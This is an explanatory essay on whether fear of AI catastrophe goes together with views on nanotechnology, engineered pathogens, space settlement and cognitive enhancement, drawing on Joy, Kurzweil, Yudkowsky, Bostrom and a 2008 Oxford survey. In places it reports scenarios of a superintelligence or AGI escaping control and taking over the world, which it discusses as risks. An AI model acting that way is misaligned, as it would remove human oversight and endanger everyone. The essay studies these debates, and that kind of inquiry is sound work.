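# Do views on AI risk go together with views on other advanced technologies?

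## What is being compared, and what would count as a correlation?

The dispute over AI catastrophe is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future, and what companies and governments should do if it could. It mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some people who fear superintelligence want to speed up nuclear power, gene editing and space settlement, while others distrust all of these technologies. Whether fear of AI tends to come with fear of other advanced technologies depends on which people are counted and exactly what they are asked.

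### The parties to the dispute

Safety advocates think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, so they want governments or companies to slow or constrain AI development. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, said that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". People well outside specialist organisations now share versions of this worry. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026), the argument peaked in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive and other heads of AI companies then called for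 a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that later in the year Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a ban on superintelligence.

Accelerationists want technology in general, including AI, to develop as fast as possible with few restrictions. An online movement took up the name in 2022 as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Texas Public Radio distinguishes it from an overlapping "tech right", represented by figures such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks, which also opposes regulation but puts more weight on American dominance over China. The distinction matters when comparing views on AI with views on other technologies, because wanting to beat China at AI is not a reason to want human embryos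 edited quickly.

Not everyone who dismisses AI catastrophe is an accelerationist. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown, yet he told TVW that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts people in the debate into "doomers", "boosters" and "realists". Doomers and boosters expect very capable AI soon, while realists do not. Boosters and realists both think that extinction should not be a big worry at present. People who do not fear AI catastrophe therefore include both technology enthusiasts and people who doubt the industry's claims, and an average across all of them may describe neither group well.

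Transhumanists and bioconservatives have a different and older quarrel, about whether people should use technology to alter themselves. Transhumanists favour extending human abilities and lifespan beyond present limits. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2005), they think enhancement should be widely available, adults should have broad discretion over what they do to themselves, and parents should normally choose for their future children. Bioconservatives oppose using technology to alter human nature because they believe it would damage human dignity. Bostrom's examples are the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose unease he traces to religious or near-religious sentiment, and Francis Fukuyama, who argues on secular grounds. Bostrom favours enhancement, so he is describing bioconservatives as an opponent, and he concedes that his sketch skips many nuances.

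These labels concern different questions, so two of them can apply to the same person. Bostrom helped draft the original version of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998). The version that the association Humanity+ adopted in 2009 expresses hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings and humanity's confinement to Earth. It also calls for urgent work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known safety advocate, was once one of the optimists, as the journalist Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. A bioconservative may fear AI as another threat to human nature, or may hardly think about it.

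### The other four technologies

*Space settlement* means permanent communities beyond Earth. Its supporters hope that if humanity lived on several worlds, it would survive a disaster on any one of them and have far more resources. Critics fear wars between settlements and the military use of techniques for moving asteroids. The settlers might not be like people alive today. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines extropianism, a relative of transhumanism, as the belief that we should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds.

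*Genetic engineering* means altering the DNA of an organism. The main medical hope is to cure or prevent disease, and if doctors alter an embryo, its descendants can inherit the change. The technology raises two separate fears. One is that altered germs could become more lethal. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, which led to concern that a similar change would work in smallpox. The other fear is that modified and unmodified humans might end up trying to exterminate each other. For this reason, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes to rebut them, would class all inheritable modification of humans as a crime against humanity.

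*Molecular nanotechnology* is a proposal for machines that would build objects atom by atom. It has little in common with the nanomaterials already on sale in coatings and sunscreens. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists applications including very powerful computers, the end of ageing and disease, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. The best-known fear is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume whatever is around them. Nielsen defends the idea against ridicule by pointing out that something like it has happened on Earth at least twice, at the origin of life and when oxygen-producing microbes transformed the atmosphere.

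*Cognitive enhancement*, or human intelligence augmentation, is the use of genetic, medical or electronic methods to raise people's mental ability. Supporters hope it will lead to better science and wiser decisions, and some hope it will produce people clever enough to make AI safe. Others worry about inequality and discrimination, which Bostrom accepts could become serious. Nielsen adds that enhancement might help against a rogue AI but also create new opportunities for misuse.

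The categories overlap, and some are too broad for a person to hold a single opinion about them. Editing an embryo's genes to raise its intelligence is both genetic engineering and cognitive enhancement. Embryo selection, in which parents choose among IVF embryos by their genetic scores, can be used for enhancement without altering any genes. "Genetic engineering" covers both a cure for an inherited blood disease and a weaponised virus, and Bostrom sees no inconsistency in regulating bioweapons strictly while promoting medical genetics and enhancement. "AI" is similarly broad. A respondent can like a chatbot and want superintelligence banned without contradiction, because, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, halting work on more powerful models would leave everyone free to keep using the present ones.

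### Risk, pace and restriction

A person can hold at least three views about a technology: how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, whether its development should go faster or slower, and whether the state should restrict it. People who give a high estimate of risk will often want slower development and more state restriction, but the estimate doesn't commit them to either.

People can expect a technology to do harm and still not want it slowed, because the pace they prefer also depends on its benefits. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that they would applaud even some technologies that hurt bystanders. Their example is the coal that London burned while it industrialised, which caused much lung disease but, they believe, left the world better off. They put superintelligence in a separate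 category because building it gambles with the whole species. So their wish to stop superintelligence does not imply that they consider other technologies harmless.

Someone who sees two technologies as existential dangers may still want one of them soon, because the total risk can depend on which arrives first. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom called the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism a serious threat to the survival of intelligent life on Earth, and he thought a badly designed superintelligence could turn the planet into paperclip factories. He still wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". A superintelligence that arrived first and went well could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. If *n* is the chance of catastrophe from nanotechnology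 and *s* is the chance from superintelligence, the total risk with superintelligence first is *s*, assuming it then deals with nanotechnology. With nanotechnology first, the total is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*, which is larger. For example, with invented figures of 10% for *n* and 20% for *s*, the totals are 20% and 28%.

The calculation assumes that *s* stays the same however long humanity waits. If researchers used the extra years to learn to build superintelligence safely, and *s* fell from 20% to 5%, then developing nanotechnology first would carry a risk of 14.5%, and waiting would be safer. So two people could agree that both technologies are dangerous, and even agree on today's odds, but still disagree about which one to slow. Differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, is also concerned with the order in which technologies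 arrive.

Nielsen is a milder case. He worries about engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and easily built nuclear weapons, and has come to see science and technology as a whole as the threat. Yet he writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the broader concern to future generations. He would appear alarmed by technology in general on a questionnaire about risk, but mainly by AI on one about priorities.

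Wanting a technology to develop more slowly is also different from wanting the state to restrict it. A company can slow down without any law, and several AI executives say they want a slower race. Rodriguez argues that competition prevents any of them from going first, which is a reason to involve the state but a further step in the argument. Someone can also want a technology to spread and still want rules for it. Bostrom defends wide access to genetic enhancement and accepts that society may regulate to protect a future child from harmful interventions. Views on restriction also depend on attitudes to government, so a libertarian and a social democrat with the same fears may disagree only about restriction.

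A fair comparison therefore uses the same kind of judgment for both technologies, such as the estimated risk of AI and of nanotechnology, or the preferred pace of each. Much of the available evidence mixes different kinds of judgment, for example by comparing fear of AI with approval of enhancement. Such comparisons are informative, but a person can fear enhancement a little and still approve of it.

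### Correlation within a group and across groups

Two views correlate within a group when members who hold one are more or less likely than the rest to hold the other. The correlation can differ from group to group, and it can be different again in the combined group. The invented figures below show how this can happen among 1,000 people, 900 from the general public and 100 from technology circles.

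| Group (invented figures) | Fear AI | Of these, favour enhancement | Do not fear AI | Of these, favour enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (900) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Technology circles (100) | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 560 | 148 (26%) | 440 | 192 (44%) |

Among the public, people who fear AI are half as likely as others to favour enhancement. In technology circles there is no link, because 80% favour enhancement whether or not they fear AI. The phi coefficient, a standard measure of association between two yes-or-no answers, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no association. It is about −0.22 for the public, exactly 0 for technology circles and about −0.18 for everyone together.

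The pooled figure is close to the public's because the public makes up nine-tenths of the sample. If half the sample came from each group, and opinions within each group stayed the same, 51% of the fearful and 59% of the rest would favour enhancement. The gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 8. Pooled correlations from surveys that over-recruit specialists can therefore differ from the correlation in the population as a whole.

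Comparing the groups with each other gives a different result. Technology circles fear AI slightly more than the public does (60% against 56%) and favour enhancement far more (80% against 29%). Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that fear of AI goes with support for enhancement, but the pattern comes from the difference between the groups. Within each group, people who fear AI are no more likely to favour enhancement than people who don't.

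People who fear AI can therefore be warier of other technologies on the whole, even while the people who write and campaign about AI catastrophe are unusually keen on those technologies. Finding out whether fear of AI itself makes a difference requires comparing people who fear AI with people from the same circles who don't.

### Why prominent people are not a sample

A sample supports conclusions about a population when everyone in that population had a known chance of being included, or when the researcher at least knows how the selection was skewed. Prominent people's views are instead recorded because they write well, hold office, or hold an opinion striking enough to repeat, and people with any of these traits may also have unusual views on other subjects.

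Neither the AI safety community nor the accelerationist movement has uniform views. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained that no single text unifies the AI safety community, so they addressed their reply to Yudkowsky as its central figure. Focusing on one person is reasonable in a debate but doesn't show how common his views are. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that some of their pro-technology positions are unpopular among the readers they expect. Among accelerationists, The Independent describes e/acc as deliberately fragmented, with supporters who see no need to agree on every point and who care more about what they oppose.

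In the invented example, a reporter who interviewed only people in technology circles who fear AI would find that four in five favour enhancement, compared with about one in four among all people who fear AI. The interviews would still be useful, because a single safety advocate who campaigns for enhancement is enough to refute the claim that fear of AI always comes with distrust of technology, and the advocate can explain how the two positions fit together. But a survey is needed to find out how many people hold both positions.

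## What have people who fear AI said about nanotechnology and engineered pathogens?

Writers on human extinction have long listed molecular nanotechnology and engineered pathogens beside AI among its most likely causes. If fear of AI is part of a wider fear of powerful technology, people who fear AI should be especially likely to fear these technologies too. To a large extent they do. Some of the best-known people who warned about AI around 2000 warned about nanotechnology in the same texts. But one of them wanted to give up the most dangerous research on all of these technologies, while others wanted superintelligence built as fast as possible, partly as a defence against nanotechnology.

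### Drexler, Joy and relinquishment

The fear of nanotechnology began with the engineer Eric Drexler, who was also enthusiastic about it. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described a future in which molecular nanotechnology could make almost anything cheaply and cure almost any disease. But some of the machines might copy themselves, and in a passage that Joy quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He proposed using nanotechnology to build a shield that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. He also founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology.

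Bill Joy also worked in technology, as chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Drexler's book reassured him at first, but two conversations changed his mind. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might be close, and the next year a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical.

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves and so, unlike a bomb, multiply out of control. He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies more easily than they could build a nuclear weapon, which takes rare materials and closely guarded information. The newer technologies, he wrote, would require only knowledge. He feared that intelligent robots would make improved copies of themselves and displace humanity, as a superior species displaces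 a weaker one.

Joy considered two ways of living with these dangers and rejected both. Emigrating into space would abandon most people on Earth, and the same problems might follow the emigrants. Shields would take too long to build and might be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against, since Drexler's artificial immune system could attack the biosphere. That left what Joy called relinquishment, in which people would choose not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, to limit the development of technologies they judged too dangerous.

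Joy modeled his proposal on the control of biological weapons. The United States had given up developing them without waiting for other countries, and international conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that his proposal would be much harder to enforce, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, civilian and military uses were hard to separate, and inspectors would have to intrude on trade secrets and privacy on an unprecedented scale.

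Joy comes close to being someone who distrusts all advanced technologies alike, although he was more selective than a summary of his proposal suggests. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care, and his main worry about genetic engineering was a plague released deliberately or by accident. He feared the three technologies together because they could all produce things that copy themselves. If his reasoning is right, fears of AI, nanotechnology and engineered germs should go together, but the same reasoning gives no grounds for fearing a nuclear power station, which cannot copy itself.

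### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that he shared Joy's concerns and had often defended him against people who thought the dangers far-fetched. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He argued that abandoning whole fields would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases. It would also be hard, because nanotechnology resulted from a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued in countless separate projects. And a ban would drive the work underground, leaving only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

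Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed the Foresight Institute's proposal that nanotechnologists agree not to build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on machines that carry the instructions for copying themselves. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop the copying by withholding them. Kurzweil pointed out that this safeguard is impossible in biology, because organisms carry their own genetic code. He thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in that respect, although he expected nanomachines to be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein.

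Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of 1% of the networks' benefit. He added that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because programmers improved their defences by learning from repeated outbreaks, whereas a pathogen or nanomachine that killed a large part of humanity would leave few people to learn from it.

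*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, written by a philosopher, was less friendly. It called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had already studied these questions. Kurzweil, by contrast, was more optimistic than Joy but ended up fairly close to him in practice. He wanted regulators, professional rules and even computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

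### Why some wanted superintelligence first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop superintelligence, took a third position at the time. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes how to create a smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He thought AI was the best way to achieve this and nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, so he believed AI had to come first. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

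He feared war most. He thought an accidental outbreak of grey goo could kill everyone, but considered the large-scale military use of nanotechnology far more likely and far deadlier. He expected some of the public and some politicians to oppose the project. Because he wanted it done quickly, he wrote that its supporters should be ready to fight AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed. Someone who asked him in 2000 only whether AI should go faster would have taken him for an accelerationist and missed that one of his main reasons was fear of another technology.

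Bostrom made the case more formally. His ordering argument, set out earlier, is that superintelligence should come first because, if it turned out well, it could remove the danger from nanotechnology. This works only if nanotechnology could not do the same for superintelligence. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* leaves this condition implicit, but a passage quoted in the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* states it. According to the passage, a superintelligence would greatly speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology, if it came first, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence".

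Bostrom also assumed that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble. If so, a country that relinquishes superintelligence only changes who builds it and when. Joy thought people had more choice than this, because governments had already given up two classes of weapon by treaty. But those treaties are a less encouraging precedent for AI than for engineered plagues, because they covered weapons, while superintelligence could bring enormous civilian benefits to whoever builds it.

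In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the objection to Joy's preference for relinquishment. He compared accepting a 20% existential risk with attempting relinquishment, which had a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of raising it to 60% because rogue groups would develop AI or nanotechnology in secret. The total risk under relinquishment would be 59.4%, nearly three times the 20% risk. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred relinquishment anyway because Joy could not tolerate any existential risk and so treated 20% and 60% as equally disastrous.

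The example depends almost entirely on the 1% figure. If the other two figures stay the same, relinquishment becomes the safer choice once its chance of success exceeds two in three. Joy had called verification difficult but solvable, and had not said that relinquishment would almost certainly fail, so he and Yudkowsky may have disagreed more about the odds than about how to weigh them.

### How a harder alignment problem changes the order

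The message was a reply to another subscriber, who had asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky answered that he had explained why slowing down increased the risk, and that the other subscriber should explain in as much detail why it would decrease the risk. Safety advocates now say it would do so because nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and researchers need time to find out.

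In 2003 Bostrom recognised that well-meaning programmers could make a fatal mistake in a superintelligence's goals, but he wrote mostly as if the task were to choose the right goal and build it in. He argued that a superintelligence that began with a friendly goal would keep it, because changing its goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. That argument does not help if developers cannot reliably give the system a friendly goal.

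As the earlier example showed, waiting can be safer if researchers use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence. How much they must reduce it depends on its initial size. With *n* and *s* as before, and *t* for the risk from superintelligence after the wait, waiting is safer if *n* + (1 − *n*)*t* < *s*, or equivalently if *t* < (*s* − *n*)/(1 − *n*). The table shows the result for an invented 5% risk from nanotechnology.

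| Risk from superintelligence built soon (invented figures) | Waiting is safer if that risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (waiting cannot be safer) |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 47.4% |

Two people can agree about the risk from nanotechnology and still disagree about whether it or superintelligence should come first. Suppose both put the nanotechnology risk at 5%. If one of them also puts the risk from superintelligence at 5%, that person should want superintelligence first, however much researchers might learn by waiting. If the other puts it at 50%, that person should prefer to wait, even if the extra time lowers the risk by only three percentage points.

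Yudkowsky had noticed in his plan that nanotechnology would probably make computers enormously more powerful, and that someone might then build a crude superintelligence by brute force. He expected superintelligence to follow nanotechnology by little more than the time needed to build the new computers, so letting nanotechnology go first would give researchers hardly any extra time. Waiting looks much better if nanotechnology is a long way off, because delaying AI then gives researchers more time without exposing anyone to the dangers of nanotechnology. The argument for building superintelligence first was persuasive partly because people thought they were in a close race.

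Yudkowsky describes his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had gone six years without properly revising his plans, and finally had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." By the time he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, he wanted everyone else to stop too. His case shows that a person can reverse his view of how fast AI should go without becoming more hostile to technology in general. It is harder to say how many others gave up the ordering argument for the same reason.

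### The 2008 survey in Oxford

A small survey taken between those two periods covered a wider group. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
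|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants gave nanotechnology weapons and AI the same probability of causing human extinction, higher than for any other single cause. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. They thought a nanotechnology accident was one-tenth as likely to cause extinction as nanotechnology weapons were. Yudkowsky also thought war was the bigger danger.

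Unlike the medians for the other risks, the median for AI is the same for a disaster that kills a billion people as for one that kills everybody. For engineered pandemics, it falls from 10% to 2%. Medians from different questions do not combine into a proper conditional probability, but the pattern suggests that many participants thought an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors, while an engineered pandemic would leave many.

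These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They did not report how many people answered. They also left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe. *The End of Humanity*, Reason's dispatch from the event, ran under a magazine headline about whether the end would come from "Nukes, Nanotech, or God-Like Artificial Intelligences".

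The survey also cannot show whether fear of AI and fear of nanotechnology went together, even among the people it surveyed. The median answer was 5% for both risks, which could come from people who gave 5% to both, or from one group worried about AI and another worried about nanotechnology. The report plots individual answers separately for each risk, so readers cannot match one person's answers across risks. Later surveys of forecasters allow this comparison for AI, biological and nuclear risks.

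Eight years after Joy's essay, the participants, who took the risks seriously, were still divided in their advice to policymakers on nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement. Some proposed not funding these technologies, while others proposed crash programmes so that responsible people would have the technologies first and could use them against other dangers.

### Why nanotechnology dropped out of the debate

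Nanotechnology no longer has the place beside AI that it had in 2008, partly because Drexler withdrew the scenario that had made it famous, the "grey goo" of runaway self-replicating machines. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper that the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as a scientific answer to the fear of grey goo. According to a news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that runaway replicators were possible in theory but that large-scale manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

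That removed much of the danger of an accident but did little about weapons, which the Oxford participants feared most four years later. The technology's slow progress probably did more to change minds. Joy had thought the breakthrough to Drexler's machines quite likely within 20 years, and Yudkowsky had feared it might come as early as 2005. Both dates passed without it. Prominent chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, had meanwhile argued that the science behind the machines was doubtful. By contrast, AI grew from a speculative danger into a large industry.

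The word "nanotechnology" also changed meaning. According to notes on a conversation with Drexler published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a large funder of AI safety work, it now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science and the making of very small devices. Drexler had come to prefer "atomically precise manufacturing" for his own idea. People asked today whether they fear nanotechnology are therefore likely to give answers about coatings and computer chips. Drexler also turned to AI, arguing in a London talk that existing AI systems should change how people expected superintelligence to emerge (Drexler, 2018).

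Molecular nanotechnology still comes up in the debate mainly as something that a superintelligence might invent. As early as 2003, Bostrom listed it among the technologies that the first superintelligence would probably develop quickly. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology with bioweapons and swarms of drones among the destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress could bring. Some people who use nanotechnology to illustrate how an AI could defeat humanity add that their argument doesn't depend on the example, because a sufficiently capable AI would find another method just as good.

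This reverses the relationship in the ordering argument, where superintelligence was a possible protection from nanotechnology. Now superintelligence is the most likely source of that danger. A person who expects an AI to invent deadly nanomachines may report high risks from both technologies because of a single fear. A correlation between the two answers would then be weak evidence of a general attitude to technology.

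### Engineered pathogens

Engineered pathogens are still part of the debate because they depend on far less speculative science than nanotechnology does. Even in 2000, Joy and Kurzweil, who disagreed about relinquishment, held similar views on them. Joy's chief objection to genetic engineering was that it could lead to a man-made plague. Kurzweil wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he wanted regulators to oversee the field and scientists to develop defences. Neither proposed giving up medical biotechnology.

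The Oxford participants also agreed more about pathogens than about AI. Sandberg and Bostrom reported much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology and in systems to detect threats early. The participants discussed enforceable international legislation and a global body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Some participants suggested crash programmes to develop AI or nanotechnology first, but nobody seems to have suggested one for engineered pathogens. Such a programme makes sense only if the technology can protect people from other dangers, which a deadlier pathogen cannot do.

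Bostrom's support for both strict bioweapons rules and medical genetics fits the same distinction. Wanting tight control of engineered pathogens is weak evidence of hostility to technology, because enthusiasts like Kurzweil want it too. Attitudes to altering human beings, where the benefits and the objections are both larger, better separate enthusiasts from people who are hostile to technology.

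## Do people who fear AI favour making humans more intelligent?

Some of the best-known AI safety advocates favour making humans more intelligent, partly because they fear AI. They think nobody alive is clever enough to make a superintelligence safe, so they want to halt its development and use the time to raise people who are. This counts against the theory that fear of AI belongs to a wider distrust of powerful technology, because bioconservatives oppose cognitive enhancement. But other safety advocates have resisted the plan as too slow, too risky or too close to eugenics.

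### Stopping AI and augmenting people

Yudkowsky and Soares consider alignment possible. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human researchers are nowhere near a solution and cannot reliably tell whether they have found one. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. In most fields such overconfidence does limited harm, because experiments eventually correct it. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

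Many AI researchers hope to have AI systems solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human scientists can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its answer. They would rather have smarter humans work on it. Humans come "pre-aligned", they say, because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly augmented person would still have a human brain and emotions.

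They hope mainly that greater intelligence would improve people's judgement. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not. They would still make mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. The main example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. His case shows that some people can reason well without much feedback, but it does not show that raising intelligence generally cures overconfidence, and much of the criticism of the plan is about this limitation.

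Yudkowsky and Soares think the halt has to come first, because alignment might take many augmented researchers years or decades, and even people well past Einstein's level would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race. They therefore ask readers who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about enhancement later. They admit that the enhancement plan is uncertain and call it one of several that deserve investment. They also accept that a team of engineered geniuses might try to seize power, but think the danger is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

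Yudkowsky sounded bleaker in a 2023 interview, recorded the day after *Time* published his call for a moratorium on large AI training runs. He said a sane planet would shut AI down and work on making people smarter, but he did not expect this one to. He wanted any ban to exempt AI built purely for biology and not trained on text from the internet. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long shot, and listed others, such as using brain scans to train people out of rationalising, or scanning whole brains and running them as computer simulations. He considered simulated brains quite dangerous, though far less lethal than AI. He has also discussed enhancement in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview in The Trajectory's series on governing advanced AI.

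Fear of AI only partly explains why Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement. They also consider modest enhancement "a net-positive technology on its own terms", so they would presumably favour it even if nobody were building AI. They see it as urgent because of the danger from AI, but they were probably open to it because they generally like technology.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement

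Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic engineering of future children, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He also wants people to stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to stigmatise that work like experiments that make viruses more dangerous. By AGI he means an AI that has flexible, general intelligence and can improve itself, and he thinks it would probably take over the world soon after someone built it.

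In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification and existential risk, Benson-Tilsen begins with Bostrom's reversal test, which checks for bias towards the status quo. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AGI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to happen to be the best one for avoiding it, so raising it would probably help. He says this is not proof. In a later essay, he raises the objection that societies have adapted their laws and customs to people as they are, so a large change in either direction could do harm.

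His stronger argument is that extra intelligence should help people trying to build a safe AGI more than people trying to build any AGI at all. People who want any AGI can keep trying, because their failures kill nobody and they can learn from them. People who want a safe one may have to get it right the first time, and would then depend more on theory and foresight. He suggests that the same holds in other fields such as surgery, where anyone with a knife can cut into a patient but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do afterwards.

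He also expects indirect benefits. If millions of very able people were curing diseases and inventing things, society would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same rewards. More intelligent AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger, and those who still ignored it would face criticism from people who were obviously cleverer and better informed.

It seems optimistic to expect people to act more cautiously if they understand the danger of AI better. Several heads of AI companies already acknowledge the danger and keep building because of competition. More intelligence might still help them negotiate a way out of the race.

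### How much embryo selection could add

Benson-Tilsen is interested in "strong" amplification, a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. That would turn an average person into a genius, or a genius into one of the best in the world. Embryo selection, the simplest genetic method, would not produce a gain that large in a single round, as a short calculation shows.

An embryo's genetic score adds up the small estimated effects of many variants in its DNA. Parents already use such scores to reduce the risk of disease. If they chose the embryo with the highest score for IQ, the expected gain would be

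gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of genetic potential for IQ among embryos of the same parents, and *r* is the correlation between the scores and that potential. The term *i*(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population. If genes account for half the variance and half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings, then σ = 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points.

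| Embryos to choose from | *i*(*n*) | Gain with perfect scores | Gain if scores capture 10% of the genetic variance between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |

Returns diminish because an extra embryo helps only if it beats the best one so far. The second embryo has a 50% chance of that, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. With perfect scores, the second embryo adds 4.2 points, while the eleventh to the hundredth together add 7.3. A gain of 30 points would take roughly 20,000 embryos, but couples who use IVF usually have a handful.

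The last column is based on more realistic scores, although the 10% is an assumption. Researchers build scores by comparing large numbers of mostly unrelated people. Some of the variants they find may simply be more common in families with more money or education, and these don't help parents choose among their own embryos. The gain is proportional to the correlation *r*, so a score that captures a tenth of the variance still gives almost a third of the maximum gain. For a couple with ten embryos, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could matter across a whole population but would not produce another von Neumann.

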